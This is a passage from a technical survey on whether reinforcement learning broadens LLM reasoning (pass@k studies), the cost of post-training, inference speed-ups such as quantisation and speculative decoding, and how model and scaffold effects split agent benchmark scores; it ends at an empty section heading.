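Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its pass@1 averages 16%, but with 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, while its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

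Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the original models caught up, and usually overtook them, within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses could explain this result, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems each model had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained one for 23 of 25. Distilled models, by contrast, could solve problems that their original versions couldn't.

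In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a model may have gained new ability even if its pass@256 falls. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, its chance of success is probably around 1 in 8, and its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. More training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of answers the model gives, which can make it fail on other problems. In their runs with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training set raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

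Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the original model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in training, but the model stopped being able to solve a larger number of others. Chance explains part of these changes, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Their second experiment is better evidence. They updated the model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight, making those wrong answers less likely, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's.

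Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome depends on the task. In mathematics, pass@1024 mostly fell. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the Qwen model rarely solved before training, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), yet 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts, which are too few to show that a strategy is new. Cheng and colleagues also prove that making rare strategies more common can raise pass@k even if the model gains no new ones.

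The latest studies find that much of the new ability that models appear to gain from reinforcement learning comes from limits on how long they can think. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the versions their developers started from, and divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the original model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part never added more than 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. On a group of problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the originals 44%, but the originals reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. The originals were all reasoning models already, most of them distilled from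 stronger ones, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) identifies a similar problem with the baseline. Reinforcement learning seemed to improve results at large k when neither model could think at length, but most of that advantage disappeared when the original model could also use up to 16,000 tokens for thinking. Under equal conditions, training still raised first-attempt accuracy by 7.2 points and shortened the answers by a quarter. Ariel and colleagues found the same problem in tests of chain-of-thought prompting, where the size of the gain depended on what the baseline model was free to write.

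For facts and short mathematics problems, most of the evidence suggests that training mainly makes models more reliable at what they could already do. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tests factual recall. Its trained models led clearly at up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed by 256. If training mainly makes rare successes happen on the first attempt, some of its gains overlap with those from repeated sampling. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, going from 1 attempt to 256 added 37.9 points after five training passes and 32.9 after twenty.

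Agents look different. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a 7-billion-weight model a search tool. On questions that needed one search to inform the next, reinforcement learning widened the set of questions the model could answer, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data shrank it by as much. On plain mathematics, training with the tool changed nothing. Cursor likewise found that the average and the best-of-several scores of its coding agent rose together during training. (The best of a small number of attempts can also rise when a model only becomes more reliable, so Cursor's result is weaker evidence.)

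Improvements in per-step reliability compound over long tasks, which may explain much of the difference. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each of which must succeed, and training raises the chance of success per step from 90% to 99%. Before training, the agent completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. After training, it succeeds 37% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but in practice the agent can now do a task it couldn't do before. The effect is smaller for real agents because they can go back and fix mistakes. But Epoch AI also notes that reinforcement learning has made tasks possible that no amount of inference allowed before, including many in METR's tests.

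### The growing cost of reasoning training

Khatri and colleagues calculate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. That is more than the 1% or less typical of fine-tuning in the 2023 survey, but still small. DeepSeek says R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, which cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for 101,000 of those hours.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why developers then spent so much more on post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in everything afterwards. In Epoch AI's illustration of the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training.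 OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon, so it focused on post-training a smaller model, and GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with probably less training compute. SemiAnalysis goes further and says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of gains in OpenAI's flagship models came from post-training alone.

Post-training compute could grow this quickly only because it started so small. Tripling post-training when it costs 1% as much as pre-training adds about 2% to the total bill, but tripling it when the two cost the same doubles the bill. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pre-training to parity in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch did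 not expect such growth to last much more than a year. Cursor has since reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training ended up using more compute than the base model's pre-training.

The cost of fine-tuning now depends on its purpose. Copying an existing ability into a smaller model still costs very little, as DeepSeek's distilled models show, though someone must first pay to train the larger teacher model. For frontier models, reasoning training has become a major expense, and the performance curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted flatten as compute grows.

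Reinforcement learning can also make a model more expensive to run. It made R1-Zero's answers much longer, and users pay for the extra tokens. Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He read the charts as showing that 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics test from 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training raised it from 33% to 66%. Without rounding, these figures imply about 4,000 times more training, not 10,000. Epoch AI, which discusses Ord's analysis, considers the data too limited for a firm conclusion, partly because models learn more than twice as fast with newer training recipes. Training can also shorten answers, as it did in *Steepest Paths First*, where the original model already reasoned at length.

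Published training costs also leave out most of the work of finding a recipe. DeepSeek's $294,000 doesn't include its earlier experiments on a smaller model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. It also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once the experiments are counted, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

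## Measurements of inference efficiency and what cheaper inference buys

Reasoning training makes models write longer answers, and an agent may call its model hundreds of times for one task, so the cost of each token now matters more. Engineers can lower that cost on the same chip in several ways, most of which work because a chip writing text for a single user spends nearly all its time fetching weights from memory.

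### Reading the weights takes longer than using them

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the weights from memory again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works out the time for a model with 70 billion weights on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 GB. The chip's memory delivers 2,000 GB a second, so each token takes at least 70 milliseconds, which is about 14 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.45 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. (The model is too big for one A100, but spreading it over several chips leaves the ratio unchanged.)

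Reading the weights takes 156 times as long as the arithmetic for one token, so in principle the chip could process 156 tokens per reading before arithmetic became the bottleneck. The chip can use this spare capacity on a prompt, because it has all the prompt's tokens at the start and can process them together. It has to generate the output tokens of a response one at a time, because each depends on the one before.

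Fast chips don't even reach the speed their memory allows. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models with 7 to 8 billion weights generating text for a single user. The cheap L4 chip reached 81% of its peak memory speed, while the much more expensive H100 reached only 27%. Part of the loss comes from starting the many small programs that make up one pass through the model. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts this overhead at up to about 30% of the time per token on an H100.

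| Technique | What it reduces | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | Readings of the weights per request | None beyond rounding |
| Stored attention results | Repeated processing of earlier text | None beyond rounding |
| Lower-precision numbers | Bytes per weight | Usually small errors, occasionally severe ones |
| Mixture-of-experts design | Weights used per token | A different model, chosen before training |
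| Faster low-level code | Idle time and trips to memory | Usually none beyond rounding |
| Speculative decoding | Passes through the large model | None beyond rounding |

The qualifier "beyond rounding" matters because chips add numbers in a different order when the batch or the software changes, which rounds the results slightly differently. This sometimes changes the choice between two nearly equal tokens, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the attention code and got different text on 39% to 55% of prompts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that the average answer ranged from 674 to 737 tokens across batch sizes, with no consistent trend. So these techniques can change the text of an answer, but they don't make answers systematically worse.

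### Batching and stored attention results

Batching generates the next token for many requests each time the chip reads the model's weights. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects published timings for mid-sized open models. In one example, Gemma 3 12B ran on an H100 with 256 tokens of output per request. A single request took 3.73 seconds, and 256 requests together took 14.07 seconds. The chip therefore produced 68 times as many tokens per second, while each user waited 3.8 times as long. Because requests finish at different times, modern serving software uses continuous batching, which *SLIM* (2026) describes as admitting new requests and removing finished ones between tokens.

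Batching more requests helps less once arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. *Dissecting GPU Utilization* puts that point at 25 to 49 requests on an H100, far fewer than the simple calculation gives for the A100.

Memory also limits batching. A model uses every earlier token to predict the next one, so the chip stores intermediate results for those tokens in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Each request needs its own cache. *PipeMax* (2026) calculates that 512 requests of 1,024 tokens each would need about 133 GB of cache for Qwen3-32B, more than a typical chip can hold. The chip also has to read each cache separately, so batching doesn't spread that work across requests. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that a small model with a batch of 512 requests still used less than 20% of the chip's arithmetic capacity because memory was saturated.

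Prompt caching keeps these stored results between calls, as Codex does when it resends a conversation. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the saving in more than 500 sessions of a web-research agent with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions. With the best caching strategy for each model, the bill fell by 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46% for GPT-4o and about 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The wait for the first token fell by only 6% to 31%. Nearly all the saving came from caching the standing instructions. Caching the whole conversation made GPT-4o's wait for the first token 8.8% longer, probably because it stored tool results that no later session would reuse. The bill also depends on providers' prices. They charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for stored input, according to *Silent and Costly* (2026).

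### Fewer bytes, fewer weights and faster code

Quantisation that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the weight data the chip must read to a quarter. In theory, a single user's text then arrives four times as fast. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to the rise in memory speed over two generations of Nvidia chips. In the timings that Kadvani and colleagues collected, 4-bit weights made single requests only 1.35 to 2.12 times as fast, because the chip also has to convert the weights back to 16 bits and read the key-value cache. With 256 requests at once, Gemma 3 12B ran just 1.02 times as fast, because arithmetic had become the bottleneck and the chip still did it in 16 bits. Formats that do the arithmetic in 8 bits should keep some of their gain in large batches, but Kadvani and colleagues found no public test of this for models of that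 size.

The loss of quality depends on the format and the task. In the same collection, 8-bit versions stayed within 0.8 points of the original on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and 4-bit versions lost 0.4 to 1.6 points. Two of the 4-bit versions lost about 4 points on school mathematics, well outside the sampling error. Small models seem to lose more. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, found that in one 4-bit format the model with 375 billion weights lost 0.6 points and the one with 32 billion lost 1.1. In another 4-bit format, models with 3.7 and 0.9 billion weights lost 6.9 and 5.3 points.

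Speed measurements alone don't show whether a model still answers correctly. *The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas* (Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on three chips. With 8-bit weights, the model kept 99.4% of its accuracy and took 61% to 65% as long per token. With an uncalibrated 8-bit key-value cache, it ran at normal speed but answered none of 200 mathematics questions correctly.

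Fine-tuning can reverse some of the loss in quality from quantization. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Quantize the Target, Quantize the Drafter*, trained a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-4B to imitate the original. Quantization had lowered its instruction-following score from 82.5% to 80.5%, and the training raised it to 82.9%.

Weights can also be stored in fewer bits without changing their values. A standard 16-bit weight uses 8 bits for its exponent, which sets its rough magnitude. *SpecPilot* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a format that stores most exponents in 4 bits, because most weights within a channel have similar magnitudes. A separate list holds the exceptions. The resulting 12-bit weights decode to exactly the original values and made four models 1.19 to 1.28 times as fast for single requests.

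A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion weights but uses 3.6 billion for any one token, so a single request needs about a sixth of the reading and arithmetic. In a batch, different tokens need different experts, so the saving in reading shrinks. If every token picked 8 of 128 experts at random, one token would need 6% of them and a batch of 32 would need 87%. All the experts also have to be in memory, and DeepSeek-R1 takes up 670 GB. *BOOST* (2026) notes that memory speed still limits how fast such models generate text. Developers choose this design before pre-training, so engineers can't add it to a finished model to speed it up.

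The gains from better low-level code vary widely. The code in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) beat FlashAttention-4, a highly tuned program for computing attention, by 7.3% on average over 24 cases. Most of that gain is for training or for models that can look ahead in the text. The new code was 1.5% slower at the calculation that an ordinary language model uses to read a prompt. Less polished software can be improved more. In a test that Kadvani and colleagues cite, the serving program vLLM produced 2.93 times as many tokens per second as its rival SGLang on the same chip and model, both with default settings.

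### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic to check guesses. One round goes as follows:

1. A small, fast program called the drafter guesses the next k tokens.
2. The large model processes all k guesses in one pass, which gives its own probabilities at every position.
3. The software accepts guesses from left to right until the first rejection. If the large model always writes its most likely token, a guess passes only if it is that token. If the model samples at random, a guess passes with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q, where p is the large model's probability for the token and q the drafter's.
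4. The large model's pass supplies one more token, either a replacement for the rejected guess or an extra token after k accepted ones. When sampling, the software draws a replacement from the probability that the drafter had left uncovered, which makes the final text follow the large model's distribution exactly.

Each pass therefore gives at least one token. If every guess passes with probability a, the first guess adds a tokens on average, the second adds a², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is

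1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a).

For a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is 3.36. Drafting takes time too. If one step of the drafter takes a fraction c of the time of a pass through the large model, a round takes 1 + kc passes' worth of time, and the speed-up is the number of tokens divided by 1 + kc. Liu and colleagues measured c at about 0.125 for a 70-billion-weight Llama model with a 1-billion-weight drafter. For an 8-billion-weight Qwen model with a 0.6-billion-weight drafter, they estimated 0.375. With a = 0.8, those costs give:

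| Guesses per round | Tokens per pass | Speed-up at c = 0.125 | Speed-up at c = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 1.95 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 3.36 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 4.33 | 2.16 | 1.08 |

Longer drafts always yield more tokens per pass, but with a slow drafter the extra drafting time soon outweighs the time saved. On school mathematics, the Qwen drafter had more of its guesses accepted than the Llama drafter (81% against 75%), but the Qwen model gained much less speed.

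The formula is optimistic in two ways. First, it assumes that later guesses are as likely to be accepted as earlier ones. In one model that Liu and colleagues tested, the acceptance rate was 0.92 for the first guess, 0.68 for the second and 0.38 for the third. Second, it assumes that checking several tokens takes no longer than producing one, which is true only while the chip has spare computing capacity. Batching uses up the same capacity. With EAGLE, a popular drafter that reuses the large model's internal results, Llama 3.1 8B was 1.73 times as fast with one request and 1.21 times as fast with 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) measured a speed-up of over 2.5 times for a coding agent with one request, and a slowdown once the batch exceeded 32. *JS²* (2026) found that in large enough batches even a single guess per round can make a system slower.

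The pattern has exceptions. In *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B gained more from speculative decoding in large batches than in small ones. With long texts, reading the key-value caches can keep memory bandwidth the bottleneck at any batch size, which leaves some computing capacity idle.

The choice of drafter can affect the speed-up as much as the batch size does. The kind that needs the least compute searches the earlier text for the last few words and guesses that whatever followed them before will follow again. Liu and colleagues found that its speed-up was up to twice EAGLE's on code editing, where the output repeats much of the input, but it made the model slightly slower on Tumkur and colleagues' prompts.

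Li and colleagues made inference faster than the standard software does by having AI agents redesign speculative decoding for particular models and chips. On an H100 with one request, Qwen3.8-27B went from 184 to 416 tokens a second in three rounds. In the first round, the agents had the model check a branching tree of guesses instead of a single sequence. In the second, they introduced the 12-bit weights. In the third, they added a rough 8-bit pass that checked one draft so the drafter could continue from there, and one exact pass then verified both drafts. On a different chip, the complete system was 10.87 times as fast as plain decoding, while the standard version was 4.46 times as fast.

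With batches, the rough extra pass made the system 13% slower, because checking guesses now took significant extra time. The agents instead set one limit on guesses for the whole batch and filled it with the most likely guesses across all requests. This and other changes raised the speed-up from 1.94x to 3.93x in batches of 16 to 24. For Gemma-4-12B, the standard version had run at 0.68 times the speed of plain decoding, and the redesigned version ran at 2.09 times. The slowdowns in large batches are therefore partly due to engineers having tuned the methods for single requests.

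### When speed-ups multiply

Quantisation, batching and speculative decoding can all draw on the same spare arithmetic capacity, which a chip has while it reads weights from memory. An A100 can process 156 tokens in the time it takes to read 16-bit weights once. Reading 4-bit weights takes a quarter as long, which leaves time for only 39 tokens. Speculative decoding with four guessed tokens processes five tokens per request, so it uses up this capacity at about 31 simultaneous requests with 16-bit weights and about 8 with 4-bit weights, though real chips reach their limits with fewer.

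*Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured this conflict on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. With 16-bit weights, checking a tree of 60 guesses took less than 1.2 times as long as producing a single token. With 4-bit weights, it took 1.8 times as long. On a consumer chip, adding the tree to the 4-bit model gave no further speedup. To address this, the researchers added a mid-sized model that turns the tree into a single sequence of guesses before the large model checks it. A 4-bit model with 70 billion weights then ran 2.78 times as fast as without speculation, compared with 2.12 times for the best version that checked the tree directly.

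Kim and colleagues report enough timings to compare the speed-up from combining the methods with the product of their separate speed-ups. The table gives speed-ups for single requests to Qwen3.5-4B, calculated from the latencies they report.

| Input length | 4-bit weights alone | Drafter alone | Product | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 2.26 | 2.13 | 4.82 | 3.87 |
| 2,048 tokens | 2.24 | 2.41 | 5.39 | 3.83 |
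| 8,192 tokens | 1.98 | 1.33 | 2.63 | 2.26 |

Combining the two techniques gives a larger speed-up than either alone, but 14% to 29% less than the product of their separate speed-ups. The comparison is approximate, since the drafter may have had different training in the two set-ups. Drafting time probably explains part of the shortfall. If quantisation makes the large model twice as fast but doesn't change the drafter's speed, c doubles. In the worked example, raising c from 0.125 to 0.25 cuts speculation's speed-up from 2.24 to 1.68, so the two techniques together give 3.36 instead of 4.48. Kim and colleagues then quantised the drafter as well, which raised the measured speed-up at 2,048 tokens from 3.83 to 4.19.

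Using less memory can also speed up inference indirectly. A 70-billion-weight model needs at least two 80 GB chips at 16 bits per weight, but only one at 4 bits. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) points out that avoiding data exchange between chips can save more time than the smaller weights do. The 12-bit format also doubled the room for key-value caches in Qwen3.8-27B, which makes larger batches possible.

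Speed-ups to different parts of a job don't multiply either, even if they don't interfere with each other. If an agent spends 80% of its time writing tokens and the rest on things like running tests, making the writing 4 times as fast cuts the total time to 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4 of the original, so the agent is 2.5 times as fast. Even infinitely fast writing would only make it 5 times as fast. Successive improvements to token speed therefore speed up the agent less and less, unless the tools become faster too.

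### Turning cheaper tokens into solved problems

If inference becomes ten times cheaper, a user can pay a tenth as much for the same work or make ten attempts at each task for what one used to cost. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the pass@k formula gives a 40% chance of at least one success in ten.

That calculation is for one task, but a benchmark score is an average over many, so a low score doesn't show how much repeated sampling could help. Suppose a system scores 5% because it has a 10% chance of solving each task in half of the benchmark and no chance on the rest. With ten attempts per task, it would solve 33% of the tasks on average. If it scores 5% because it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, it would still solve only 5% with ten attempts.

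Measured curves usually lie between these extremes. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), experiments by Brown and colleagues in 2024 found that coverage, another name for pass@k, follows roughly a power law in the number of samples. Later work attributed this to the wide spread of difficulty, with many problems that a model solves only very rarely. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) writes the law as

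log(coverage) = −ζ × k^(−α),

where k is the number of attempts and ζ and α are constants to fit. Each doubling of k then shrinks the logarithm by the same factor. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage on a set of hard geometry problems from 60.3% to 68.9%. If those two points lay exactly on such a curve, 32 attempts would reach 76% and 64 would reach 82%.

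A system that generates several attempts still has to pick the right answer. In the geometry experiment, a trained selector chose among the attempts, and its accuracy was 37.9% with 8 attempts and 38.0% with 16. Doubling the attempts raised coverage by more than eight points but barely improved the answers a user would receive.

Program tests, proof checkers and answer keys can pick out the right answer from many attempts, but even a fairly good checker limits the success rate if it passes some wrong answers. Suppose the system with a 5% chance of success per attempt is paired with a checker that passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 5% of all attempts are right and pass, and 4.75% are wrong and pass, so the first answer to pass is right only 51% of the time. Ten attempts give a right answer in 33% of cases, compared with 40% with a perfect checker, and no number of attempts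 can raise the rate above 51%.

When there is no checker, the usual substitute is majority voting. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that the accuracy voting can reach depends on whether the model's most common answer is right. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among thousands of attempts will almost always choose that wrong answer.

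For someone with an underused chip, the cost of repeated sampling can rise much more slowly than the number of tokens, because the chip can process attempts at the same problem in one batch. At the Gemma timings, 256 attempts would take less than four times as long as one. A busy provider has already filled its batches with other people's requests, so it has to charge for most of the extra work.

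### Cheaper training and cheaper search

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is a form of repeated sampling, since the model has to write a group of answers before each update. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports how long this takes for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. Starting from the base model, one training step took 151 seconds, including 100 seconds of writing answers. Speculative decoding cut the writing to 57 seconds (1.77 times as fast) and the whole step to 108 seconds (1.41 times as fast). Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose along almost the same curve with and without it. Because the other 51 seconds of the original step would remain, instant writing would make training at most about three times as fast.

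Drafting too far ahead reduced speed here too. For a version of the model that already reasoned at length, drafting 7 tokens ahead instead of 3 raised the tokens per pass from 2.77 to 3.48, but cut the speed from 1.53 to 0.71 times that without speculative decoding. Speculative decoding also helps less if the system already updates the weights while it writes the next answers. In that set-up, it made each step 1.24 times as fast.

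Other groups report savings of similar size. *EfficientRollout* (2026) cut the time spent writing answers by up to 24.2% and the time for the whole training step by up to 15.6%. *Beat the long tail* (2025) cut writing time by over 30%, with the same reward curve, by drafting more for the longest answers. The longest answers delay each step because the update can't begin until every answer is finished. Switching on speculative decoding on its own may save much less. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found a gain of only 10% in the worst of its common configurations.

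Lower-precision numbers carry an extra risk in training. Iso and colleagues treat learning speed as throughput multiplied by effectiveness (how much the model learns from each batch of answers). A quantised copy generates answers faster, but they come from a slightly different model from the one being updated. Khatri and colleagues had found that small numerical mismatches of this kind can lower the level of performance that reinforcement learning reaches. Speculative decoding avoids the problem because its answers still follow the large model's distribution.

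Automatic scaffold and prompt search also consists mostly of running a model on tasks, so cheaper tokens allow more searching. Testing four times as many scaffolds gives more chances to find a good one, but also more chances to pick one that scored well by luck, as in HarnessOpt-Bench. Running each scaffold four times as often halves the random error from the model's varying answers, but doesn't reduce overfitting to the chosen tasks.

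## Studies that cross many models with many scaffolds

Researchers can run each of several models in each of several scaffolds on the same tasks to see whether the scaffold that works best with one model would also help a better model, which a test with only one model can't show. The differences between models then represent everything that training has improved, though better models have often been trained with more compute as well as better methods.

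An example with two models and two scaffolds shows how the analysis works. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a public leaderboard that runs the same models in different scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes some of the leaderboard's results on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 coding tasks. The two scaffolds are SWE-agent, which is designed for fixing code, and the Generalist, which the leaderboard's developers use on several kinds of task.

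| | SWE-agent | Generalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 46% | 12% | 29% |
| Average | 57% | 23% | 40% |

The model part of a score is the model's average minus the overall average, which is 11 points for Claude and −11 for GPT-5. The scaffold part, calculated the same way, is 17 points for SWE-agent and −17 for the Generalist. The pair part is the remainder. For Claude in SWE-agent it is 68 − 40 − 11 − 17 = 0, and it is also zero for the other three scores, because SWE-agent adds 34 points to both models. In logits, the pair parts are about 0.1 in either direction. Researchers usually report shares of variance, which come from squaring the parts. The squares here are 121 for the model and 289 for the scaffold, so the model accounts for 30% of the variance and the scaffold for 70%.

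### Two coding leaderboards

On larger samples, Bulut attributes most of the variance to the model. The first analysis uses 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, which give 83,000 pass-or-fail results. Bulut models the log-odds of a pass as the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and a pair effect (δ), minus the task's difficulty. Bulut assumes that each kind of effect follows a bell curve centred on zero and estimates each curve's variance. The model's share is the variance of the model effects divided by the sum of all three variances. The table gives the shares, with the variances in brackets.

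| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% (1.66) | 38% (1.19) | 9% (0.29) |
| SWE-bench Verified, the 35 runs where models and scaffolds cross | 81% (5.11) | 14% (0.85) | 5% (0.31) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% (2.40) | 8% (0.22) | 4% (0.10) |

The split for all 166 runs is misleading because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds run only one model. Suppose a model appears only in its developer's scaffold, that scaffold runs no other model, and the system is 2 logits better than average. The fitting procedure divides those 2 logits in proportion to the estimated variances, giving about 1.06 to the model, 0.76 to the scaffold and 0.18 to the pair, but no measurement supports that division because the data include only the total.

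Bulut therefore removed every run whose model had only one scaffold or whose scaffold had only one model, and repeated this until no such runs remained. That left only 10 models and 10 scaffolds, so the intervals for the shares of variance are wide. They run from 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the scaffold and 2% to 14% for the pair. The scaffold's interval just includes the raw figure of 38%. The scaffold's share fell mostly because the model variance tripled, which may reflect a wider range of ability among these 10 models. The scaffold variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85.

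Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a better design, because more than half of its 55 models appear in at least two scaffolds and systems usually attempt each task five times. The interval for the scaffold's share is therefore narrower, from 4% to 14%. The benchmark's developers also ran many models in one reference scaffold, Terminus 2. Bulut estimated the model effects without those runs, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the same models' ability in Terminus 2, so models that do well in other scaffolds tend to do well in that one too.

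### Whether the effects add up

If δ were always zero, gains from training and scaffolds would add exactly in logits. Bulut tested this by refitting the equation without δ. Where models and scaffolds cross, the fit worsened by 185 on SWE-bench Verified and 181 on Terminal-Bench, on a measure that would rarely exceed 4 by chance. The gains are therefore not strictly additive on either benchmark.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from much of the same data. Its equation has no pair term, and it was tested on combinations missing from the data used to fit it, although that data included each model and scaffold separately. Given one success and one failure at random, the equation rated the success as more likely 93% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 92% on Terminal-Bench. Most of that accuracy comes from differences in task difficulty,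 since a baseline using only each task's average success rate managed 85% and 84%, so the results support additivity less strongly than the headline figures suggest. A better test is to give every combination its own ability, which is equivalent to adding a pair term. This improved predictions only slightly on most benchmarks, and not detectably on Terminal-Bench.

The two findings are compatible, because a test on tens of thousands of results can detect a pair term that has little effect on predictions. On Terminal-Bench, δ has a standard deviation of 0.31 logits. If the model and scaffold effects together predict a 50% success rate, the actual rate will be between 42% and 58% for about two-thirds of pairs. On SWE-bench Verified the range is 36% to 64%, which is wide enough to matter when choosing a system. For Terminal-Bench runs whose model and scaffold had both appeared elsewhere, Bulut's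 predictions were off by 4.1 points on average. Predictions that simply averaged the same model's other runs were off by 4.9 points, so knowing the scaffold helped a little.

Besides interaction, δ includes luck, differences between versions of a scaffold, and differences in the number of attempts. Faulty data can dominate it. Bulut discarded two runs whose files contradicted their reported scores. Leaving them in would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

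*Coding Agents Have Converged* makes a stronger claim about the same leaderboard, that the better scaffold for one model can be the worse one for another. It made nine comparisons, each of two scaffolds across two models, and in six of them the gap between the scaffolds depended significantly on the model. One comparison was between Agentless, an open scaffold, and EPAM's coding agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EPAM's agent solved 53% of the tasks, 2 or 3 points more than Agentless. With GPT-4o, it solved 26%, about 12 points fewer than Agentless.

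No change of scale can remove a reversal, but this one depends heavily on which EPAM submissions are counted. The 53% is the average of three submissions with the same model, which scored 40%, 55% and 63%. If only the lowest had been counted, EPAM's agent would have trailed Agentless by roughly 10 points with Claude and 12 with GPT-4o, leaving almost no interaction between model and scaffold. The significance test doesn't account for this variation between submissions because it resamples tasks, not runs.

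The same study's evidence that model and scaffold effects are additive is also weaker than it looks. Adding a model effect and a scaffold effect explains 98.9% of the variance in 20 average scores, but the equation has 16 adjustable numbers and would explain about 79% of the variance even if the scores were random.

The size of the pair term also doesn't show whether scaffolds help strong models more or less. A 5% share could result from either pattern, or from some scaffolds happening to suit some models. A researcher would have to check whether a scaffold's benefit rises or falls with the model's ability to learn whether better training makes scaffolds more or less useful. Ge and colleagues also warn that additivity may stop holding as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds.

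### Controlled experiments with very different shares

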